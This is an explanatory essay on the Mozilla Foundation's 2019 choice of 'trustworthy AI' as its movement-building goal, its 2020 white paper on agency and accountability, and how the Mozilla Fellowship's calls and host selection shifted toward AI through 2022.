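# Mozilla Foundation's 2019 turn to trustworthy AI and its effect on the Mozilla Fellowship

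## Why did Mozilla choose AI as its main cause in 2019?

The Mozilla Foundation is an American nonprofit that owns the Mozilla Corporation, the company that makes the Firefox web browser. In 2019 the Foundation made artificial intelligence the main theme of its work outside the browser, under the name "trustworthy AI". It began looking for a new goal in the summer of 2018 and publicly announced its choice in August 2019.

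Mozilla began in 1998 as an open source project, in which anyone could read and contribute to the code, and the Mozilla Foundation followed in 2003. According to *Foundation*, an overview on Mozilla's public wiki, the Mozilla Corporation builds and sells products, while the Foundation funds, connects and campaigns with people outside the organisation, which Mozilla calls movement building. Mark Surman, then the Foundation's executive director and now a member of its board, led the turn to AI and wrote most of the posts that document it.

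The Foundation's movement-building strategy dates from January 2016. Its theme was "internet health", which covered privacy and security, openness, decentralisation, digital inclusion and web literacy. The Foundation pursued it through an annual Internet Health Report, a yearly festival, consumer campaigns and the Mozilla Fellowship. The Fellowship funds technologists, researchers, policy specialists, artists and activists to work on these issues, some of them inside a host organization such as a civil society group.

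### The search for a goal in 2018

In September 2018 Mozilla finished evaluating its first years of movement building. According to *Foundation/AI*, a later Mozilla wiki page with a timeline of the process, it concluded that its theory of change, the map from its activities to the results it wanted, was too broad and that it needed a specific and measurable direction. The Foundation had already tried a narrower theme that year, "your data and you". Staff, partners and funders liked having a theme but wanted to know what outcomes Mozilla was after. The Foundation therefore decided to choose an "impact goal", a single ambition to focus its programmes for the next three to five years.

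Between July and November 2018 Mozilla collected more than a dozen candidates from staff, fellows and partners and cut them to four:

- *Better machine decision making*: people understand when machines are making decisions for them, work alongside the machines and can fix mistakes.
- *Online ad economy*: nobody uses what people click on, look at or buy to manipulate their behaviour without their consent.
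- *Respect online*: women and gender minorities can share opinions and ideas without fear.
- *Digital bodies*: people control the digital copies of their face, voice and DNA.

Mozilla judged the candidate causes by their possible impact, their chance of success, the progress allies were already making, the likely public response, and the fit with its own expertise and programmes. The executive team recommended machine decision making, the board discussed the recommendation on 15 November 2018, and Mozilla announced the goal that month.

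The wiki lists five reasons for the choice. Mozilla expected the goal to let it influence public debate by asking tough questions about AI, concentrate work already under way, collaborate more and better, communicate more clearly, and measure progress against milestones. Only the first reason concerns AI. A campaign on online harassment or the ad economy could have provided the other four benefits, so the list better explains why Mozilla wanted a specific goal than why it chose AI.

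In April 2019, Mozilla wrote in the planning page *Foundation/AITheoryofChange* that it had chosen AI because it saw AI as the next generation of computing and internet technology. In December 2020, it wrote that the web was defining where computing was going when Mozilla started, so the project worked on web standards and a browser. It said that large stores of data and the algorithms that use them now played the same role.

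Surman made a more concrete case to the public in *How to keep AI from turning into the Terminator*, a January opinion piece for CNN (Surman, 2019). He focused on the systems that choose the next YouTube video or Facebook post rather than on rogue machines. He worried that systems built to keep people watching would feed them more extreme material, and he cited Mozilla fellow Renee DiResta's work on how anti-vaccine activists exploited Google's algorithm to spread disinformation.

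AI was also broad enough to include much of what the rejected goals covered. Digital advertising was one of three main topics in Mozilla's 2019 Internet Health Report, according to *Better machine decision-making, rethinking digital ads, and smart cities* (Price, 2019). One of the art projects the Foundation funded that year dealt with facial recognition through smartphones. But harassment is absent from the list of first steps that Surman published in March.

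### Narrowing the goal

Surman gave that list in a post on 6 March 2019, which grouped the year's work under three aims. To "shape the agenda", Mozilla would give AI more attention in the Internet Health Report and at its festival, fund artists working on subjects such as automated censorship and discriminatory hiring, and bring in senior fellows to examine how Europe's data protection law might apply to AI. To "connect leaders", it would promote the work of fellows and their hosts, fund the teaching of ethics to computer science students, and focus its hosted fellowships heavily on AI in consumer technology. To "rally citizens", it would add more AI products to its buyers' guide, Privacy Not Included, and campaign on misinformation before the European elections.

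Surman admitted in the same post that Mozilla was still some way from a clear goal. He planned to act first and refine the thinking along the way, so the Foundation was already steering fellowship places towards AI about four months before the board agreed what the AI work was for.

All three lines consist of funding, publicity and persuasion. Mozilla also did its own AI engineering, including Deep Speech, a speech recognition project, and Common Voice, a collaborative project on open voice technology. But in a second post that spring, Surman (2019) called Mozilla's work on AI technology "modest at this point" and gave this as one reason for making AI a movement-building goal. Mozilla wanted an early say in how AI developed but could not get one by writing code alone. Surman thought it could get further by working with allies around the world.

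Surman also listed the remaining options. Mozilla could help people question or opt out of automated decisions, act as a watchdog over companies, press for open source software and training data, defend rights such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, or concentrate on one region, perhaps Europe. By May the shortlist was accountability, agency, rights and open source. The planners had dropped the regional option because they preferred to let individual programmes decide on geography.

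On 23 April, Surman proposed limiting the work to consumer technology, meaning general-purpose internet products for a wide audience: social networks, search engines, online shops, home assistants, phones, fitness trackers and self-driving cars. He left military AI, job-application sorting and facial recognition by police and immigration authorities to organisations such as AI Now in the United States and AlgorithmWatch in Europe. He thought Mozilla should play a supporting role in those areas. He called the decision "90% decided" and asked readers what it might miss.

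Mozilla based this choice on conversations with nearly 100 AI experts and activists. *Our thinking around AI*, a Mozilla Foundation staff essay from late 2020, begins, "Early on, I wasn't convinced." Mozilla's products did not depend on AI, and plenty of organisations were already working on it. The conversations persuaded the writer that few of those organisations looked at consumer applications and that too few watchdogs checked whether companies kept their promises about ethical AI.

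This is the best reason Mozilla gave for focusing on consumer technology, though it rests on Mozilla's own summary of the interviews. The gap was probably narrower than the essay suggests. In his January article, Surman had praised the Center for Humane Technology and the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci for their work on addictive design and YouTube's recommendations, which are clearly consumer technology. Mozilla also drew the line around consumer technology loosely. Surman had put the sorting of job applications outside it, while the 2020 essay listed systems that determine which jobs people qualify for among the everyday uses of AI that concerned Mozilla.

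Surman and the Foundation's board made the final decision. After a public comment period in May, the board considered the question in July, and on 28 August the Mozilla Foundation (2019) announced that it would work for AI that gives people control, which it called agency, and for real penalties when AI causes harm, which it called accountability. It stated its long-term goal as "In a world of AI, consumer technology enriches the lives of human beings."

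Surman attributed the choice of agency and accountability to the community consultations and offered no argument against the other two options, rights and open source. The Mozilla Foundation kept part of the rights option in its 2020 white paper, which set out the full reasoning, by treating privacy as a matter of agency and discrimination as a matter of accountability. Open source did not become a separate principle.

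### From "better machine decision making" to "trustworthy AI"

The new name came out of the same months of discussion. Surman described the August goal as much more focused than the "better machine decision making" language from earlier in the year. The old phrase left unclear what "better" meant and who was responsible for it. Its definition covered users' ability to understand automated decisions and fix mistakes. The August version added consequences for companies that cause harm.

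Mozilla also had practical reasons for choosing the new term. It explained on its wiki that "AI" was fuzzy, but that a broad audience recognised it and industry and policymakers used it. Mozilla considered other people's terms for good AI, such as "ethical", "responsible" and "healthy", and took "trustworthy" from the European Union's High-Level Expert Group on AI. It briefly defined trustworthy AI as AI that is "demonstrably worthy of trust", with privacy, transparency and human well-being as key considerations and accountability for harms. Sharing a term with European policymakers presumably also made it easier to talk to them.

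Mozilla changed the name sometime between the spring of 2019 and the August announcement. Its own timeline dates the change to "by March", which is too early, because Surman's post of 6 March and the planning page from April both still use "better machine decision making" throughout.

### How much money followed

Mozilla planned to put about 60% of its movement-building programme resources into the AI goal (50–60% elsewhere on the same wiki page) and to keep about 40% for other internet health issues. According to Mozilla's archive of the decision, the 2018 theme of personal data had received the same share as the AI goal. The 2019 plan therefore replaced one lead theme with another and would not have made the Foundation's spending more concentrated.

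The August announcement also named two sums. The larger, $3.5 million, paid for the Responsible Computer Science Challenge, a competition for professors who build ethics into undergraduate computing courses. This figure is an imperfect measure of Mozilla's turn to AI because Mozilla shared the cost with Omidyar Network, Schmidt Futures and Craig Newmark Philanthropies, and because the competition began before the board had discussed the AI goal. The partners opened it in October 2018 and awarded prizes between December 2018 and April 2021, according to Northeastern University's *Responsible Computer Science Challenge*.

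The smaller sum, $2 million, went to fellowships and awards for engineers, artists, lawyers and activists working on trustworthy AI. This figure shows most clearly what the new goal meant for individuals. In May 2020 the Mozilla Foundation put its total for art projects and fellowships on AI's effect on society at about $4 million over roughly the previous year. The periods overlap, so adding the two figures could count some of the money twice.

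In December 2020, Mozilla gave a much larger figure, writing that its conversations with people in the field had led it to focus "the $20M+ that it spends each year on movement building" on trustworthy AI. Read literally, this means the whole movement-building budget. At the planned 60%, AI's share of $20 million would be about $12 million. In the white paper it released the same day, Mozilla mentioned only "a significant portion" of the programmes, and on its *Internet Health* page the Mozilla Foundation mentioned "a majority" of the work. Both descriptions are consistent with 60%, so the $20 million is best understood as the size of the movement-building budget, with AI as its main theme. The share may have grown after 2019, but Mozilla's posts do not break down the total, so they cannot be used to check this.

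### Objections

The most direct objections came from readers. *Digging Deeper on 'Trustworthy AI'* (Surman, 2019), the copy of the August announcement on Surman's own blog, drew 19 comments, several of them warm. One reader called the mission "scary to say the least" and recalled companies that had promised to improve communication and ended up selling data. Another expected AI to follow corporate interests whatever Mozilla did, and doubted that trustworthy AI would spread beyond Mozilla's supporters.

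Longer criticism followed in 2020, after Mozilla laid off about 250 people, a quarter of its workforce. The critics addressed Mozilla as a whole and did not single out the AI goal. Paterson, in *Firefox usage is down 85%*, pointed out that the browser's market share had fallen from 30% to 4% in a decade while Mozilla spent heavily on side projects and saved too little. Bicking (2020), who was one of those laid off, argued in *Firefox was always enough* that the right focus had always been to win more Firefox users, because most of Mozilla's money came from search engines that paid for placement in the browser.

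The financial argument against the AI goal is fairly weak. Paterson put Mozilla's income at up to $500 million a year, and $20 million is 4% of that. Giving the full $20 million to Firefox would hardly have rescued the browser.

Bicking writes in his essay that some colleagues had told him Firefox existed to give Mozilla a say among the engineers who write web standards, because the makers of popular browsers carry weight there. He thought this a terrible purpose for a browser, but it does describe how Mozilla had influenced the web. The white paper credits regulators, web developers, consumers and Firefox with freeing the web from Microsoft's control in the early 2000s. Mozilla had no product comparable to Firefox in AI and was counting on other people to build one.

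Other critics disliked the role Mozilla had chosen. *What I want from Mozilla* argues that Mozilla should leave product advice to the technology press: "we don't need it to navigate the world of AI for us". The 2020 staff essay had offered a reason for giving such advice. Informed customers would choose trustworthy products, companies would respond, and policymakers, who use the same products, would take notice. Mozilla presented this as a hope and offered no evidence that buyers of smart speakers behave this way.

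Taggart Tech's *The Mozilla Cycle, Part II* (2025) argues, more harshly, that Mozilla's real aim is its own survival and that its mission is broad enough to justify almost anything. The Foundation had started looking for an impact goal because it also found its direction too broad. Yet the sentence the board agreed on in July 2019 contains nothing to measure, and the targets Mozilla drafted for 2020 mostly counted its own activity: 25 collaborations with partners, 10 awards or fellowships on data stewardship, and 3 million page views.

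## What does the white paper "Creating Trustworthy AI" argue?

In "Creating Trustworthy AI", Mark Surman and the Mozilla researcher Becca Ricks set out a plan for achieving Mozilla's 2019 goal of trustworthy AI. They described what is wrong with AI in consumer products, proposed two principles for fixing it, and listed the changes in industry, products, public demand and law that would have to come first. Mozilla called the paper an action plan rather than traditional research when it released the final version.

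### How Mozilla drafted the paper

Mozilla published a draft, version 0.9, on 14 May 2020 and the final paper on 15 December. Surman introduced the draft in Mozilla's *Request for comment*, and readers had until the end of September to respond. Mozilla's staff also planned to map who was already working on trustworthy AI, partly to steer Mozilla's fellows, funding and publicity towards the best projects.

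About two months in, the Mozilla Foundation's *AI white paper reflecting on the feedback we've received so far* (2020) summarised the criticism. Readers found the definition of consumer technology confusing, thought the draft relied on Western examples, and wanted more attention to racial justice and to Black scholars such as Timnit Gebru and Ruha Benjamin. Data scientists objected that bias comes from engineers' choices as well as from datasets. For example, a team that accepts a model once it is right 99.99% of the time is choosing to let it fail one person in 10,000, or 100,000 people in a service with a billion users.

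More fundamentally, some readers objected that the draft took the use of AI for granted. They thought certain systems should never be used, for instance where a decision needs an explanation and the model is too complex to explain. The Foundation agreed that the paper had to acknowledge this.

Many of these early readers already had ties to Mozilla. The Foundation thanked 18 current and former Mozilla fellows, along with nine outside organisations, including the European Commission and the Polish digital rights group Panoptykon. The fellows therefore helped to shape the agenda that would later govern their own programme. They knew the subject well, but because Mozilla had funded them, they were unlikely to question whether it should have an AI agenda.

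In December Mozilla said the comments had led to sharper definitions of AI and consumer technology, a more prominent place for racial justice, and a wider range of geographic, racial and gender viewpoints. It did not list the point that some systems should not be built, and none of the paper's sixteen short-term outcomes involves leaving any system unbuilt. The geographic change was partial, since Mozilla still acknowledges in the final version that many of the paper's examples come from the European Union and the United States.

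### What the paper means by AI and by "trustworthy"

The Mozilla Foundation defines AI very broadly, to include simple algorithms and automation, complex machine learning systems, and "the social actors involved in maintaining those systems". This breadth suits a paper about consumer products, because a person denied a loan has the same complaint whether the lender used a neural network or a short formula. Under this definition, almost any software that sorts or ranks people counts as AI.

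The final version of "Creating Trustworthy AI" defines trustworthy AI as AI that is demonstrably worthy of trust and "considers accountability, agency, and individual and collective well-being". This adds agency and collective well-being to the earlier definition on Mozilla's wiki. But requiring AI to "consider" accountability is weaker than requiring accountability for harms, as the earlier definition did. The stronger requirement appears in the paper's two principles instead.

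Mozilla took the word "trustworthy" from the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group, which had 52 members and presented its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019.

The comments broadened what the paper counts as consumer technology beyond what Surman first proposed. While the draft was open for comment, the list of such products on Mozilla's wiki included neither algorithmic lending nor hiring platforms. The final list includes both.

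### Seven challenges

The Mozilla Foundation's *Executive Summary* of the paper names seven problems with the way companies develop AI:

- *Monopoly and centralisation*: only a handful of very large companies have the resources to build AI, which stifles competition.
- *Data privacy and governance*: developers often collect, store and share people's data invasively.
- *Bias and discrimination*: models and data reflect existing prejudice, and marginalised groups suffer most from the results.
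- *Accountability and transparency*: many companies do not reveal how their systems work, so outsiders cannot easily call them to account.
- *Industry norms*: companies release products quickly and do not question the assumptions built into them.
- *Exploitation of workers and the environment*: AI depends on hidden, often badly treated labour and on large amounts of energy and natural resources.
- *Safety and security*: attackers may exploit AI systems in increasingly sophisticated ways.

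Surman's launch post refers to eight challenges, probably because of a difference in layout. The Mozilla Foundation's library entry for the paper, *Trustworthy AI White Paper* (2020), lists the climate crisis separately from the exploitation of workers, which makes eight items with the same content.

### Agency and accountability

Ricks and Surman answer these problems with two principles, agency and accountability, which the Mozilla Foundation's *Introduction to the Theory of Change* sets out. Agency means that companies design all AI "with personal agency in mind", with privacy, transparency and human well-being as key considerations. This principle is proactive because it applies from the design stage onward. Accountability means that companies answer for it when their AI discriminates, abuses data or makes people unsafe. Ricks and Surman call this principle defensive because they think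 there will always be some harm and some bad actors, however well designers work.

A video recommender shows how agency and accountability fit together. In an interview with Matsakis (2023), *Mozilla's Mark Surman on what worries him about AI*, Surman gave YouTube as an example of agency, saying that a viewer should be able to tell the system to show fewer violent videos, or less of whatever it has just recommended. The company has to build this control, and a model that responds to it, before release. If the recommender still steers people towards false medical advice, the control does not help people the advice has already harmed. Accountability then requires that the public can put pressure on the company and that a government can enforce rules against it.

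The two principles also depend on each other. A regulator cannot act on harmful recommendations without evidence of what the system recommended and to whom, so accountability requires the transparency that Mozilla places under agency. The prospect of a penalty, in turn, gives the company a reason to design with care. Surman told Matsakis that accountability has to exist to make developers think about the effects of what they deploy.

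The balance is different for an automated loan decision. An applicant cannot tell the lender's model to behave differently, and may have no other lender to go to. The applicant's agency is then limited to knowing what data the lender uses and why it refused. Commenters in 2020 distinguished transparency from explanation, which matters here because a lender may be open about how it built and tested a model and still be unable to explain why the model rejected one person. Most of the protection has to come from accountability, through a regulator or court that can check the decisions for discrimination.

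The principles fit harm to individuals best. A viewer who asks for more conspiracy videos and gets them has exercised personal agency, but the effect on an election may be bad for everyone else. In the paper's conclusion, the Mozilla Foundation urges readers to consider collective as well as individual harms, but the principle of accountability mentions only discrimination, abuse of data and danger to people. By 2023 Surman was explicitly including misinformation and damage to elections. Monopoly and AI's energy use are among the seven challenges, but fall outside both principles as written.

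### From the long-term goal to practical steps

The theory of change works backwards from the goal that consumer technology should enrich people's lives. The Mozilla Foundation names four medium-term outcomes that would lead there. People who build AI would increasingly use trustworthy guidelines and technologies, early adopters would take up trustworthy products, consumers would choose such products where they exist and demand them where they do not, and governments would use new and existing laws to make AI more trustworthy. *Mozilla's Theory of Change* divides these into sixteen short-term outcomes, four for each.

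One of the white paper's short-term outcomes for industry norms is that employers compete for engineers, designers and product managers trained in trustworthy AI. Mozilla's contribution was the ethics teaching it already funded for computer science students at 17 American universities. The idea is that graduates would bring different habits into companies, but this could only work slowly and only if employers want those habits.

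In the paper's discussion of new products, the Mozilla Foundation looked for data governance models that other developers could build on. Its main examples were data trusts, in which trustees manage data on behalf of the people it concerns, and data co-ops, in which those people manage it jointly. The foundation thought that, "if these new models can work at scale", they could be as transformative over the next 25 years as open source software had been over the last 25, because they might give users and small developers some of the power that large companies get from holding data. That condition was the main uncertainty, and people were still building prototypes at the time.

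One of the legal outcomes in "Creating Trustworthy AI" is that regulators get the data and expertise they need to examine AI in consumer products. Mozilla later raised this idea in comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on a planned framework for managing AI risk. It wrote that developers must build AI systems so that third parties can validate and audit them, and that in some contexts governments may have to compel companies to keep data archives.

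"Creating Trustworthy AI" treats all four medium-term outcomes as necessary. It is less confident in consumers than the Mozilla staff essay of the same year, in which staff hoped that informed customers would influence companies and then policymakers. The Mozilla Foundation states in the paper's summary that consumer demand alone will not change market incentives enough. This caution is sensible, but needing all four outcomes makes the plan fragile, since success in education or product design would not be enough if governments failed to act.

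The summary introduces each group of short-term outcomes with the phrase "We'll know we are making progress when". Most of the entries give a direction but no amount, such as more investment, wider enforcement of laws like the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and more civil society groups working on AI. Some are easy enough to check, such as whether a law gives regulators access to a company's data. Whether consumers are "increasingly willing and able" to choose products critically is much harder to establish without repeated surveys and a starting figure. Mozilla did set itself one financial target for 2020 that at least partly measured other people's behaviour. It wanted to see $3 million raised for work on data stewardship, as a sign of growing support from philanthropists.

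### Where the fellowships come in

The white paper gives fellowships and awards two roles. The summary lists fellowships under regulation, as a way to work with organisations that want better internet policy. The conclusion gives fellowships and awards a wider role in "growing the movement", which means finding people who share the Mozilla Foundation's vision and giving them resources. A significant portion of the foundation's investment in trustworthy AI would go to this work. Its examples of such people are data scientists in Nairobi, AI policy analysts in Brussels, monitors of online advertising in London and privacy activists in São Paulo.

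An earlier brief on the wiki gives more detail about the fellows' work on trustworthy AI, describing some who were piloting data trusts and others who were mapping out a policy and litigation agenda for Europe. It also put fellowships and awards at $7 million, within movement-building work that cost $25 million a year. If the $7 million was also an annual figure, which the brief leaves unclear, more than a quarter of the movement-building money went to people and projects outside Mozilla's staff.

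The paper gave the fellowship a subject but said little about whom to choose. A programme meant to grow a movement can justify supporting almost any capable person in the field, and the paper's sixteen outcomes are varied enough to include the work of a lawyer, an engineer or an artist. One outcome is specifically about artists and journalists, whose work should help the public understand and criticise AI.

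### How well the argument holds up

Ricks and Surman argue that such a shift is possible because regulators, developers and consumers once freed the web from Microsoft's control. This history is good evidence that changing the web took several groups acting at once, but weaker evidence that AI will follow the same course.

Firefox was a free program that people could install in minutes and use with the same websites as before. Nobody can install a different credit model at their bank, and a person who leaves a social network leaves their contacts behind. A nonprofit with volunteers could also afford to build a competitive browser, whereas the first challenge listed in the paper is that only a few companies can afford to build AI. The story also ends awkwardly, because opening up the web broke one company's control and then let others grow just as powerful. The Mozilla Foundation gives Gmail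 and Facebook as examples of what the open web made possible, but by 2020 it was running campaigns against Facebook and against YouTube, which belongs to Google.

In the launch post, Mozilla added two other comparisons, clean water and safer cars. These may be closer parallels, at least for accountability, because people cannot test their own tap water or crash-test their own cars, so they have depended heavily on public standards and inspection.

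The paper also gives a new reason for focusing only on consumer technology. The Mozilla Foundation argues that new technologies often become normal in consumer products before governments adopt them, so influence over consumer products should carry over to government use.

The examples Mozilla gave during the consultation partly support this. Amazon's Ring doorbells passed video data to police departments, and governments turned to Google and Apple for help tracing the contacts of people with COVID-19. These cases show technology and data moving from consumers to the state, but not that good practice moves with them. Two of the paper's four outcomes also depend on people being able to choose products, and while a customer can refuse to buy a doorbell, a passer-by whom it films has no such choice.

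The paper's reliance on European and American examples matters most for the legal part of its plan. Commenters pointed out in 2020 that wider enforcement of laws like the GDPR is only useful where such laws exist and regulators have the money to apply them. They also noted that some of the most promising models of collective data governance came from Indigenous and other non-Western communities. The paper's summary makes Europe and Africa the priority regions for policy work. Mozilla had an immediate opportunity in Europe, where it filed comments with the European Commission in June 2020 on what it expected to be the world's first general AI regulation and supported the Commission's aim of a "human-centric" approach (Mozilla, 2020). The summary describes no comparable opportunity in Africa.

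### Criticism of the term "trustworthy AI"

Some critics think the term "trustworthy AI" is a mistake, though they were writing about the European Union's use of it and did not discuss Mozilla's paper. The best known is the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who was a member of the High-Level Expert Group. *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, carries extracts from an article he wrote when the group's guidelines came out in 2019. Metzinger called the term "conceptual nonsense" because only human beings can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Software can be reliable, meaning that it does what its makers intend, but if they are dishonest, its reliability makes them more effective.

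Metzinger also objected to the term on political grounds. He thought it served to develop future markets, with ethical debate as decoration for a large investment strategy. According to Times Higher Education, he told university leaders that companies practised "ethics washing" by cultivating ethical debates to postpone regulation. The mathematician Haggstrom (2019), who had worked with Metzinger on proposals that the group did not adopt, shared his disappointment. Metzinger still considered the guidelines the best in the world. *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, a 2020 Tagesspiegel Background commentary on the Commission's own AI white paper, praised the emphasis on trustworthiness but warned that governments and companies could misuse robust and transparent systems.

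Mozilla's version avoids part of the conceptual problem because its definition of AI includes the people who maintain the systems, and its principle of accountability applies to companies, which can keep or break a promise. Metzinger's complaint still applies to the phrase "AI that is demonstrably worthy of trust," which puts the trust in the technology. But little of the plan depends on that wording. For example, a rule that punishes lenders for discrimination works the same way whether or not anyone calls their software trustworthy.

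Ethics washing is the more serious risk for Mozilla, because the first of the paper's four outcomes relies on developers adopting guidelines, which a company can do for show. In the conclusion, the Mozilla Foundation says people should find it easy to switch to services that are truly trustworthy, and warns against companies that are merely "trust washing". Telling the two apart requires outsiders to inspect a company's systems, so the warning is of little use unless regulators and auditors get the access that the paper asks for.

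## How did the fellowship's calls and selection rules change?

Mozilla brought AI into the fellowship in stages. In 2019 it preferred applicants whose work fit its new AI goal but left the fellowship open to others. In 2020 it started a track with the Ford Foundation that was not about AI. From the 2022 round it required Senior Fellows and policy fellows to work on trustworthy AI, while the Ford track continued without that requirement.

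| Call | Role of AI | Where fellows worked | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 fellows | One topic among several | In host organizations, at their own research institutions, or independently | None specified |
| 2019–2020 fellows | Preferred | As in 2018–2019 | None specified |
| 2020 Tech + Society | Not required | In host organizations | Global South |
| 2022 Senior Fellows | Required | Independently, in partnership with Mozilla | None specified |
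| 2022 Tech Policy | Required | Independently and remotely | Africa, Brazil, European Union, United States |
| 2024 Tech + Society | Not required | In host organizations | Six countries on four continents |
| 2024 Senior Fellows | Required | Independently and remotely | Mainly East and Southern Africa, Europe, Brazil, India, United States |

### The fellowship before 2019

Mozilla's first fellows were technologists who joined newsrooms such as the New York Times and the Guardian from 2011. Byrd and Rankin (2021) recount this history in *Preface*, which opens an evaluation that Mozilla published. Fellowships in science and education followed, but by 2015 Mozilla had concluded that journalism, education and science were outside its mandate. Meanwhile, the Ford Foundation, an American funder of social justice work, was looking for a technology organisation that could find technologists for civil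 society groups, particularly those that had never worked on internet issues.

The Ford Foundation and the Mozilla Foundation launched the Ford-Mozilla Open Web Fellows in 2015. According to Mozilla's *Open Web Fellows*, a report on the first year, 553 people from 87 countries applied for six places, each in a different host organization. Five of the six hosts came from Ford's portfolio of internet freedom groups. Mozilla's reviewers first kept only applicants who named protecting the open web as a primary interest, so the fellowship was already screening applicants by theme years before Mozilla chose AI. The reviewers then cut the list to 80 by matching skills to the hosts' projects, the hosts picked 25 semi-finalists, and Mozilla made its offers after two rounds of interviews.

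By early 2018 any organisation could apply to host a fellow. Mozilla wanted groups working on digital inclusion, online privacy and security, transparent policy and human rights. Its call for fellows, *Seeking Fellows for a Better Internet*, closed on 20 April 2018 and sought three types of fellow. Open web activists would work inside a host organisation, scientists would promote open source practices at their own institutions, and policy specialists would work independently. Mozilla listed keeping AI accountable as one of the things fellows did, alongside stopping misinformation, giving people control of their data and making smart cities fair.

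Mozilla chose 25 new fellows in openness, science and tech policy, 11 of them in host organizations with joint funding from Ford (Mozilla, 2018). Their projects ranged from open laboratory equipment to net neutrality in Nigeria, and none of the 25 descriptions mentions AI. The cohort is a useful baseline because Mozilla selected it before settling on an AI goal.

### A preference for AI in 2019

The new theme appeared first in the call for host organisations, which closed on 3 March 2019. Opportunities for Africans, a website that reposts funding calls, reproduced the call. Mozilla and Ford were "particularly interested" in organisations whose missions or projects aligned with better machine decision making, but they also accepted those working on any of the five parts of internet health.

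Mozilla (2019) opened applications for fellows on 12 March and closed the first part on 8 April. It used the same phrase, "particularly interested", about people whose expertise fitted the AI goal. The three profiles were almost unchanged from 2018 and none mentioned AI, so a biologist who wanted to teach colleagues to share data could still apply.

Mozilla gave three examples of work that would fit the goal: researching how disinformation spreads on Facebook, building a tool that finds blind spots in cancer-detection algorithms, and campaigning for a "digital bill of rights" against invasive facial recognition. On 23 April, two weeks after the first part of the application closed, Surman proposed limiting the AI work to consumer technology. Only the Facebook project clearly concerns that area.

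Mozilla did not plan to complete its theory of change for AI until October 2019, the month the new fellows were due to start, and it published the draft white paper in May 2020. Applicants in March 2019 had little more to go on than a slogan and a line about designing AI with responsibility and ethics in mind. Reviewers had no agreed outcomes to compare projects against, so they could tell whether a proposal was about AI but not whether it would help with a particular step in Mozilla's plan.

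Byrd and Rankin write in *Investment Impact Evaluation* (2021) that Mozilla chose partners using its 2016 movement-building strategy and, later, its 2019 theory of change. The theory of change can hardly have guided the choice of hosts for 2019–2020, because Mozilla was recruiting them before it had written the theory.

Mozilla could also describe existing work in terms of the new theme. When it announced the 2018 cohort, it said that Richard Whitt, a former Google policy specialist, would study openness across different technologies. In the March 2019 call, it described him as exploring how to put powerful AI in users' hands. Whitt's project may well have developed in the meantime, but the change in wording is a reason to be careful about counting AI projects from Mozilla's descriptions alone.

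### How the hosts steered fellows towards AI

Host organizations made the preference more specific. The Mozilla Foundation's *Fellowships Host Organizations 2019/20* presents ten of them under the theme of better machine decision making. Each wrote a brief describing the work it wanted a fellow to do and the experience it was looking for. Nine of the ten mentioned AI, machine learning or automated decisions.

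Access Now, a human rights organisation, wanted research to support its policy positions on AI in particular sectors. It asked for a fellow with expertise in automation, algorithms and AI, ideally someone who could analyse automated content moderation. The fellow would work with a member of the European Union's High-Level Expert Group on AI.

Consumers International, which represents more than 200 consumer groups, wanted a fellow to help define what good AI looks like to a consumer and produce an accountability framework. Companies and others could use the framework to set standards and test products before release. The organisation hoped to inform the design of "trustworthy AI consumer products and services". Mozilla was still using the older name at the time, but the wording of its eventual goal was close to this phrase.

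The change is clearest at Derechos Digitales, a Chilean digital rights group that had also hosted a fellow in 2016–2017. At that time it wanted someone to give technical advice, write policy documents and train local organisations. For 2019–2020 it asked for projects on automated decision-making, discrimination by algorithms, automated censorship and the use of automated tools to disrupt public debate. The new brief narrowed the subject of the work but remained open to lawyers, social scientists and campaigners as well as technologists.

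European Digital Rights (EDRi), another host from 2016–2017, changed its brief much less. The 2019–2020 version covered data protection, surveillance and censorship and did not mention AI, though the fellow who went there studied AI in migration control. The Anti-Defamation League, an American group that fights antisemitism and other hatred, invited work on machine learning but also offered a fellow the chance to support people targeted by online harassment. Mozilla had rejected fighting harassment as its main goal only months earlier.

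Mozilla steered the fellowship mostly through its choice of partners. Access Now was already expanding its AI work, and AlgorithmWatch, another of the ten hosts, existed to study automated decisions. A fellow at either one would probably have worked on AI whatever Mozilla's theme was. After Mozilla adopted the new name, it described all ten partners as aligned with trustworthy AI. It also announced that Siegel Family Endowment had joined Ford in funding these placements.

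### Tech + Society in 2020

The next call moved away from AI. In September 2019, a month after Mozilla announced its trustworthy AI goal, the Ford Foundation approved a $2 million grant for a new fellowship in the Global South, called Tech + Society. Mozilla and Ford planned to place experienced technologists in civil society groups and help those groups work out how technology affected their missions.

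The Mozilla Foundation wrote in its *Fellowships host organization FAQ* that it wanted to create a "third space" where civil society groups and technologists could tackle social problems together. The FAQ's closest reference to AI was a remark that a system's benefits and harms depend partly on the data used to train it.

According to *Apply Now! Mozilla Fellows for Tech + Society*, TechCity's repost of the call, applicants had to be experienced technologists who lived in the host's country or had permission to work there. They also had to know its culture and have experience with technology and social justice, but they did not need expertise in AI.

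The hosts also changed. Capital FM's *Mozilla announces call for Fellows in Tech + Civil Society* (2020) reported that three organisations in Nairobi were taking part and wanted experts to support human rights defenders. Mozilla eventually placed fellows with two Nairobi groups, the Katiba Institute and the Poverty Eradication Network. The Mozilla Foundation's *Introducing Our 10 Newest Mozilla Fellows* names other hosts, including an Indian women's organisation, a Lebanese legal group and a Brazilian education charity. A list that the foundation published with its evaluation classifies the ten hosts under human rights, gender equity, press freedom and the environment, and none under digital rights.

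This was what Ford had wanted since 2015. In the evaluation, Byrd and Rankin describe a wish inside Mozilla from 2016 to become less driven by its funders, but Ford's priorities still mattered in Tech + Society. The purpose in Ford's grant record and Mozilla's explanation of the track both use the phrase "layering technology strategies" to describe the intended change in organisations' work. This does not show who drafted the phrase, but the track fits Ford's original aim better than it fits Mozilla's AI goal.

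Tech + Society also had little competition from other Mozilla fellowships that year. The Mozilla Foundation (2020) told would-be applicants that it had not opened applications for open web activists, scientists or policy specialists. It was supporting its current fellows through the pandemic and offered to extend their fellowships to the end of the year. It expected to recruit again in the autumn, but at the end of 2020 it paused many of its fellowship and award programmes.

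### Trustworthy AI as a requirement in 2022

During the pause, Mozilla commissioned an evaluation of the previous five years of fellowships and awards. In *Internal Mozilla Structures and Strategy*, part of that evaluation, staff reported that the programme had historically lacked a consistent strategic vision. A clear subject was one way to address this, and one staff member told Byrd and Rankin that the AI goal had already made it easier to predict what would interest Mozilla six months or a year later.

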